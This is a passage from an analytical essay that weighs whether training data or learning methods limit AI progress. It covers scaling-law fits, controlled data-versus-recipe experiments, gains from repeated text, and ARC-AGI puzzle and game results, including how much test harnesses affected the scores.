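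A more serious problem here is that the formula has no variable for pattern-finding. Model size is a poor substitute, since a large network can still learn inefficiently. A better learning method would change the constants, especially B and b. On the refit, halving the data term takes about 6.6 times as much text, but a method that halved B would do it with no new text. A large data term therefore shows that the model has not yet learned everything it could from text of this kind. Either more text or a better learner might fix that, so a large data term is not evidence that data is the limit.

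Better text could also change the constants. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a variable for data quality because a billion good tokens can be worth far more than a billion noisy or repetitive ones.

### Newer scaling laws

The 2022 formula also assumes that size and data do not interact, so that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on 404 earlier training runs and found that larger networks benefit more from extra data. The effect is small. On their simplest estimate, doubling the size raises the benefit of a little more data by about 5%. They propose raising the size and data terms together to a power k:

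L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

When k is 1, the new form is the same as the old law. On the largest runs in their own experiments, which they had kept out of the fitting, the new form reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. In the same test on the earlier set of runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two laws' predictions of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differ much more, by a factor of about 100 when extended to the amount of computation that leading companies use.

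Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that the trouble extends beyond rounding errors and beyond one formula. They took four published sets of training runs and fitted the 2022 law to each in the usual way. Then they searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in that set. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, which a better algorithm can remove. But in an artificial example where both fits were within 1% of the best possible, the estimates still differed by a factor of about 75.

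A scaling law is quite reliable within the range of the experiments but much less so beyond it, where a data shortage would matter most. Loss on ordinary text is also a weak indicator of whether a model can learn a new job. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning might be a better one, but Cunningham and colleagues note that these remain largely unpublished.

### A feedback loop that includes data

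Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a one percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by enough after one trip round the loop, progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

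Data affects how much capability better algorithms produce. If the two are strong complements, each further improvement in algorithms adds less capability, and the loop weakens. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that past algorithmic progress may have let models learn more from each token, which is a reason to doubt that the loop will weaken. Beren claims that most of this apparent algorithmic progress was better data, which would make weakening more likely.

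Cunningham and colleagues think that both may be partly right. Filtering text before pretraining looks like a gain that companies can make only once. By contrast, AI systems might help build the training environments used later, so the supply of this data could grow as the systems become more capable. More capable systems also earn more revenue, which pays for more data, but this effect is slower.

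The model allows an outcome consistent with both sides of the dispute. AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can easily check the results, while a lack of data holds back their other abilities. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate without producing AGI, because the abilities driving it would be narrow.

To see whether a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1:

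1. The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, triples each year, and so do the inputs to research.
2. The response of research to capability is unknown. It is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. Across existing models, about 2.7 times as much training computation goes with 6.5 more points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation.

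Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when measured gains from AI in programming were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

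The fourfold figure comes from a document about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gain.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Their calculation assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, but they also list an Epoch AI figure of tenfold. Using tenfold and changing nothing else doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, part of that tenfold gain may come from better data. If companies have to keep buying the data, their spending on it counts as an input, and the return to research falls again. The conclusion about acceleration therefore depends partly on how much algorithmic progress comes from better data.

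### Amodei's list

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* applies similar reasoning to science and the economy, without equations. He names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve or that it needs alongside it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists lack the measurements to choose between their theories;
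- intrinsic complexity, since chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict far ahead;
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone;
- the laws of physics.

Data is only one input, and a shortage of it often comes from a shortage of another. Cancer researchers lack data on long-term survival mainly because they have to wait years to see how long patients live. A better instrument would help them only if it measured something that predicts survival earlier.

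Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. A very intelligent system could not choose between the physicists' theories today, but it could help build a larger accelerator, or find a way to use cell cultures for experiments that once required live animals. In the terms used above, σ is low over a year and higher over a decade. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

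By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is impossible if more than a tenth of the time goes to steps that intelligence cannot shorten or run in parallel. Hosu's four-day wait for niobium would be such a step, and so would most clinical trials as doctors run them now. Amodei's guess therefore assumes that AI will redesign much of the process. That is possible, but his list does not establish it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this kind of escape mathematically for AI research. In the model, research tasks are complements, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress. But as AI improves, it takes over some of those tasks. If the share of the work that AI cannot speed up shrank from a half to a tenth, the maximum overall speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 2 times to 10 times. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computation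 for experiments prevents the acceleration, so it cannot resolve the concern raised by Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

### The missing elasticities

Without measured elasticities, these models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether data or pattern-finding is the limit. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Such figures would help, because a company that spends its budget well buys each input until another dollar would do as much good spent on any other. The share it spends on each input then reflects the relative elasticities, or at least what its managers believe them to be.

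Spending would still be an imperfect guide to whether data is the bottleneck. Companies collected much of their web text for almost nothing, though their models could not exist without it. And companies cannot buy the data that Reed says is missing, such as customers' future preferences, so it takes up none of their budgets even if it is the bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how many researchers and how much computation teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of one or both. The same could work for data and learning methods, but doubling an input is too small a change to reveal much about σ. In the equal-weights example, doubling one input raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and managers could hardly guess accurately enough to distinguish these gains. A tenfold increase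 would raise output by 82%, 216% and 333%, which are far enough apart for them to distinguish.

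## Training experiments: better data compared with better methods

Researchers can compare data with methods by training models on old and new data, using old and new methods, and seeing which change helps more. Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really better data, proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same amount of computation, to see where the gains came from. He expects the data to account for more of them. He had noticed that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to training data that resembles the tasks people test. He also expects that a model as large as GPT-4 would do much worse on every test if it were trained only on GPT-3's kind of data. These are an insider's judgements, and he gave no measurements.

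### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment much like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset. A recipe covers the network's architecture, the rule that adjusts its parameters during training, and that rule's settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a classifier, a small model they trained to predict which text would improve a language model.

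Patel and Han trained models with five amounts of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The largest amount is roughly a sixty-thousandth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. For each amount, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They split text into tokens the same way for every model, and each model could process up to 2,048 tokens at once.

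They compared the models using OLMES, a combined score from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because some collections of text are easier to predict than others. They then converted each score into the amount of computation needed to reach it. For example, if the 2019 recipe needs 10^19 operations to reach a certain score on 2019 data but only a twelfth as many on newer data, the gain from data is twelvefold.

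That is what they found. At the largest computing budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the computation, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe. They repeated each training run in these comparisons with at least three random seeds, which set the network's starting values and other chance elements of training.

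Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations, with one seed each. They fitted a formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed amount to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variance, and the rest came from noise or from particular recipes suiting particular datasets. They concluded that the gains from better recipes and better datasets are mostly independent.

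Their annual figures complicate this. The gain was 1.24 times a year from recipes, 1.51 times from data and 1.57 times from both together. The last figure compares the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, and over six years it compounds to about 15 times. If the two gains were fully independent, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. Patel and Han do not explain the shortfall. Part of the reason may be that a model with good data matches the old score on a very small budget, where better recipes have less effect. On these numbers, new data still gives the larger gain when both changes have the same starting point. For a team with the 2019 recipe and data, new data gives a 12-fold gain and a new recipe a 3.7-fold gain. For a team that has already made the other change, the gains are about 4-fold and 1.25-fold. But a team that updated its recipe first and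 its data afterwards would gain about equally from each.

### What the grid leaves out

The experiment covers only pretraining, and Patel and Han think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. They also warn that tests on small models may overstate the value of good data. A small network has little capacity, so its trainers must choose its training text carefully, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a company would have to repeat dozens of times to fill a large training run.

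Experiments on small models probably also understate the value of better methods. As networks and computer clusters grow, training tends to break down: parameter adjustments become far too large, memory runs out, or processors sit idle waiting for each other. Much research on methods has aimed to prevent these problems. Patel and Han suggest that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of computation usable, which a run of 10^19 operations is too small to show.

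The size of the gain also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a 2020 dataset drawn from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This is probably because patents and code do little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might well have reversed the order. So the twelvefold gain partly reflects how well the newer text suits these ten tests. Millidge similarly thinks Qwen3 would probably lose to Llama 2 on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody sets such a test, but the example is a reason not to treat a gain from data as a gain in general ability.

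The figure for methods is less certain than the one for data. Results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. OLMo 2's developers had published good settings for small models, but Patel and Han had to estimate those for the other recipes. They believe the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars. At the largest budget, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below GPT-2's, though it predicted text better.

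### The gains from methods alone

The opposite approach is to hold the data fixed and vary the method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Patel and Han's combined gain falls short of the product by a similar proportion, so multiplying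 separately measured improvements seems to be a poor guide to their joint effect.

A factor of 7.9 is very far from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by training transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times at a fairly high loss and 29 times at a lower one. They then extended both curves to the amount of computation that leading models used in 2023:

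- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers was worth 352 times.
- Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data was worth 3.7 times.
- All the other changes were worth 2.6 times.

Together these come to a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible explanation, alongside better ways of cutting text into tokens, many small innovations, and errors in their own curves. One co-author has said that they do not claim data must explain the remainder.

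They are right to be careful, because they compared no datasets. Their largest LSTM runs also used less than 10^17 operations, so the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating a curve by about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper accounted for a factor of 6,930 and left a gap of only about 3. That gap doubled in the later version, although no one had measured the effect of data.

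Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study that compared web datasets using 10^20 to 10^22 operations, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of each other, while the study reported a tenfold gain for a new one. This suggests that careful filtering still helps with larger models, although the tenfold figure comes from the people who built the dataset.

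In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies possible successors to language models, also gives a low estimate for methods. He argues that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, have probably been worth less than a factor of ten. He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is hardly independent of theirs.

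To check his account, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that this reduction might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. He picked these numbers to show that his account could fit the total and says he did not check them closely. Patel and Han later found a larger gain from data than from training recipes over nearly the same period.

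| Study | Comparison | Yardstick | Gain from data | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025, small models | Ten easy tests | 12.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM to 2023 transformer, extrapolated | Loss | Not tested | 3,360 times |
| Byrnes | GPT-2 to nanochat | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 8 times (guess) | 5 times (guess) |

The large difference in the last column comes mostly from where each comparison starts. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison begins after the largest improvement in methods. The second row is the most relevant to whether another such improvement could matter more than data, while the other two rows cover what has helped since then.

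### Why regressions and controlled runs disagree

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress come from fitting a curve to data on released models, including how much computation each used, when it came out and how well it performs, rather than from controlled runs. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the improvement was a factor of about 3 a year, with a 95% interval that Epoch AI gives as 1.5 to 64. A 2025 estimate by Ho and others was a factor of about 6 a year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 across families of models. Patel and Han's combined figure is only 1.57.

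Scale explains part of the difference. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If companies had switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the amount of computation, a regression would still show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 40% a year, from a single old idea. The companies really would benefit, but only because they kept buying more computation.

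Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger transformers built as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, and both descriptions are correct. Patel and Han avoid this problem by comparing recipes at fixed budgets, but those budgets are too small to reveal improvements that work only at scale.

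Another weakness of regressions is that released models differ in many ways at once. A company with more computation may also have better researchers and better data. Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that one of its author's papers assumed every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

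The studies also use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition uses loss, as does the estimate they set out to explain. Better data can teach a model to answer exam questions without making ordinary web text easier to predict, so a study based on loss can miss most of the data's value. A study based on tests will detect that value, but may overstate it if someone selected the data with similar tests in mind.

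Finally, regressions usually leave out the computation behind some of the data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using about 3% of the computation. If only the small model's training is counted, efficiency appears to rise thirtyfold, even though most of the computation went into training the large model. This can't be the whole explanation for the fast progress that regressions measure, since some of them tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

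Controlled runs are better evidence of causation because they change only one thing at a time, but so far they cover only small models and the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in computation of about 4.1 times a year, which would compound to a factor of nearly 5,000 over six years. The joint gain of 15 times from data and recipes is modest by comparison. If better methods were necessary to use even a small part of the additional computation, then the factor of 3.7 greatly understates their contribution.

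### Getting more from the same text

Other experiments keep the data fixed and increase computation. They are more directly relevant to the dispute because any improvement must come from extracting more from the same observations.

The simplest approach is to show the model the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. One model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended up with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model given 178 billion different tokens. With more repetition the benefit faded. They summarised it in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

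D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)).

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The formula does not account for overfitting, in which too many passes cause the model to memorise the training text and predict new text less well.

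Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual settings, both extra passes through the data and extra parameters eventually caused overfitting. They prevented this by increasing weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about thirty times the usual one. They also trained several networks separately from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

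Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as the amount of data the ordinary recipe would need to do equally well. Stronger weight decay was equivalent to 2.29 times the data, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text, so these gains come on top of those from repetition. The higher figure is an estimate for an infinite number of infinitely large networks, made by fitting curves to the results of other fitted curves. The best ensemble they actually trained was equivalent to 3.75 times the data. The gains were similar for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

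They report a much larger gain, 17.5 times, from further training of an existing model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight networks, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one network trained on 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%. This comparison favors the ensemble because the larger run used its original authors' settings. On the smaller dataset, smaller batches and repeated text had already raised a single network's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. A better-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might have beaten the ensemble.

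A similar problem affected research on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Earlier studies had found that these models learn better from scarce data than ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result, with a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. When they gave both models strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model. Hiding some words during ordinary training still helped a little. Xu and colleagues estimate that, when added to strong weight decay, it helps about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

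| Experiment | Change | Compared with | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Four passes | One pass over the same text | 3.7 times (from the formula) |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Any number of passes | One pass over the same text | At most 16 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Strong weight decay | Ordinary recipe with repetition | 2.3 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Weight decay and ensembles | Ordinary recipe with repetition | 3.75 times trained, 5.2 times extrapolated |
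| Xu and colleagues | Hidden words | Strong weight decay | 1.3 times |

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain in data efficiency, of 10 times. Its ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. This is the developers' own report, and the ordinary model's tuning matters as much here as in the other comparisons.

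*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows that even the number of useful passes through the data depends on the method. A batch is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Companies prefer large batches because they keep many processors busy at once. Min found that smaller batches work better for repeated text, probably because they make the adjustments noisier and so hinder memorising. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, smaller batches raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Recombining the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model represents tokens raised it to 32. For a model a tenth of that size, the number rose from 40 to 240.

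Muennighoff and colleagues found that returns fall off quickly after about 16 passes over the same text. Min's results suggest that this limit came partly from the training methods of 2023 and not only from the text. Min reports the improvements as lower loss and doesn't estimate how much extra data they are equivalent to.

The improvements take a long time, because small batches require many more steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. In Min's example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 214 passes, which would take some 6,000 processors more than 22 years. Min calls the figures illustrative, since they extend far beyond the experiments. But they show that a company could have plenty of processors and plenty of undiscovered structure in its data and still be unable to extract that structure in time.

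All these results support the view that better learning can partly replace data. They also show how far current methods are from human learning. The 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used are roughly as many as the words that, by Patel's estimate, a person hears and reads before adulthood. A model trained on them with the best known techniques performs as well as an ordinary model trained on about a billion tokens, but a model trained on a billion tokens of web text falls far short of an adult's abilities. Patel's figures imply that leading models use at least fifty thousand times as many words as people do. Closing that gap would take between six and seven successive fivefold improvements, or fewer if what people see and hear around them counts as data.

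The experiments also do not address Reed's complaint about missing kinds of data. They mainly measure the models' loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text. A method can do well on this measure even if the models it trains learn nothing about a skill the source never covers.

### When better data is itself a discovery

In these comparisons, "data" covers both the supply of pages and the methods used to select them. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. UltraFineWeb draws on many more pages than OpenWebText, but it also selects them with a trained classifier instead of Reddit users' votes. Building the classifier was itself pattern-finding, because somebody had to discover which features make a page useful to a model, and the relation had to hold for pages nobody had tried. This required no new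 instrument, and some of the useful pages had been available for years. An unknown part of the twelvefold gain attributed to data therefore comes from pattern-finding.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows more plainly why it is hard to separate better data from better methods. They trained a network on their 200 million tokens, had it write new text, and then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of the real and generated text. The second network clearly outperformed the first. Someone who counts the generated text as data will credit the improvement to better data, while someone who counts only the original tokens will credit a better method, because both networks got all their information about the world from those tokens.

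Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that automated researchers could probably find many improvements of this kind by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. If so, better pattern-finding would speed up what the studies record as progress in data. Patel and Han add that selection can bring only limited gains, since it uses up a finite stock of text.

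Other improvements in data add new material. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into ordinary text helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests without code. Companies also pay doctors and other experts to write out their reasoning. Much of it had never been recorded, so filtering existing data could not have found it.

Filtering also depends on measurement, because a company can learn which pages are useful only if it has a test that shows when a model has improved. Such tests are easy to write for school subjects but hard for diplomacy or running a company, so better filtering will help least in the fields where Reed thinks data is scarcest.

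Patel and Han used only finished datasets, so their figure of 12.0 combines the value of having more pages with that of knowing which ones to keep. Researchers could partly separate these effects by applying the 2025 filter to 2019 web pages and the 2019 filter to 2025 pages.

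## Tests that hold the evidence fixed: people and machines compared

The experiments with repeated text compared different learning methods on the same data. Other tests compare people with models. If people learn more than a model does from the same observations, the observations contained something the model didn't learn, so more data is not the only remedy. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people and models bring very different earlier experience to a test.

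### Puzzles with a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, a test designed to make earlier experience matter as little as possible. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with only two examples, in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

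The tasks require no language or schooling. They rely on ideas that psychologists think children develop very early, such as object persistence and simple notions of number and geometry. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers should be useless.

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, while an average worker hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk later solved 77% of a public set. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder tasks that combine several rules, and the average person who took it scored 60%. Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of AI system did two to three times worse on the second version than on the first, and inferred that the systems have a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But their survey describes the field as of February 2026, and later results weaken that inference. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports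 that in July, Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

These scores may not come from the few examples alone. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, believes that leading models have practised on many similar puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which number meant which colour. Yet in its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the code ARC uses. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a company could go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. A hidden puzzle would then closely resemble something the model had already practised, while the person taking the test has had no such practice.

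Some much smaller systems show what a suitable method can do with little data. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It trains on each puzzle separately and looks for a short description of it, a crude form of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that the company trained only on ARC data, in a little over four hours on one processor. By Cognizant's account, it solved about 76% of the public tasks, roughly the average worker's score.

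But its engineers had designed the network around two-dimensional grids, so they had already done some of the pattern-finding themselves. The same approach reached only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The team that won the 2025 competition on that version scored 24% and needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to do so.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

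The score depends on how few moves a player needs. For each level the player completes, it is

(h/a)²,

where a is the player's number of moves and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. If h is 10, a player who takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one who takes 100 moves scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

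A player can get new information about the game only by making a move, and the amount of computation used to interpret that information doesn't affect the score. The score therefore measures how much evidence the player needs, which makes it unusually relevant to the dispute over data and pattern-finding.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Harness | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
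| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and concern the same model, so the difference between them is not progress over time. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model using it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets long.

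Results published in July had shown the importance of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

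At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. It reached 99.9% at a lower effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. Many reports, including TNW's own, had made that comparison.

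Both harnesses give the model all the information it needs to solve each game. The gap of about 36 points therefore comes from how well the model retained what it had already worked out, not from missing data about the games or a weaker underlying model. Some of the failure in March may have had the same cause, though the older models might have done badly even with a good memory.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism fits some earlier systems better. Researchers hired by ARC Prize wrote harnesses after studying three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, preserves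 and condenses the model's own work, according to ARC Prize.

### How good the human players were

ARC Prize announced that people could solve 100% of the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. Those figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. A forum commenter, momom2, called this "basically p-hacking". The commenter's objection was that the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, and the squared formula heavily penalises players slower than that baseline.

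The objection is largely right about the 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* accompanied the release of 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games. From such records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but anyone can check the estimate against the recordings. Even so, in March a score of 0.5% on the harder hidden games was far below an ordinary person's.

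By September that gap had closed. Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it had anticipated the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn from their actions, and had expected people to keep the advantage. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

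Astra's records suggest how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the moving parts. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. It also compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no code or scratch pads, so the second test does not compare them with Astra on equal terms.

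These results took a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried plus $5 for each one they finished. Computation can apparently make up for a shortage of observations here, as we would expect from the theory of an ideal pattern-finder.

Earlier practice remains a problem because a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type as the hidden ones, even though the designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones. No one can tell from a score how much of this happened. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world.

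People also see the games as pictures, while models read them as blocks of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores on these games more than planning does. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite, because Opus 4.6 could play well through the same interface when someone gave it the right strategy. Both claims could be true if a good strategy lets a model manage with poor perception. The later paper also reports a score of 16.53% on hidden games under competition rules, which allow nine hours and no internet connection, so Astra's result doesn't mean that a cheap, self-contained system can do the same.

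### Language from a child's share of words

Astra learned each game quickly, but only after an enormous amount of training. To compare people and machines at an earlier stage of learning, researchers limit the training data to about what a child receives.

| Learner | Words received |
|---|---|
| A child, by about age 13 | Under 100 million |
| BabyLM models | 10 million or 100 million |
| A model trained on one child's head-camera recordings | About 250,000 |
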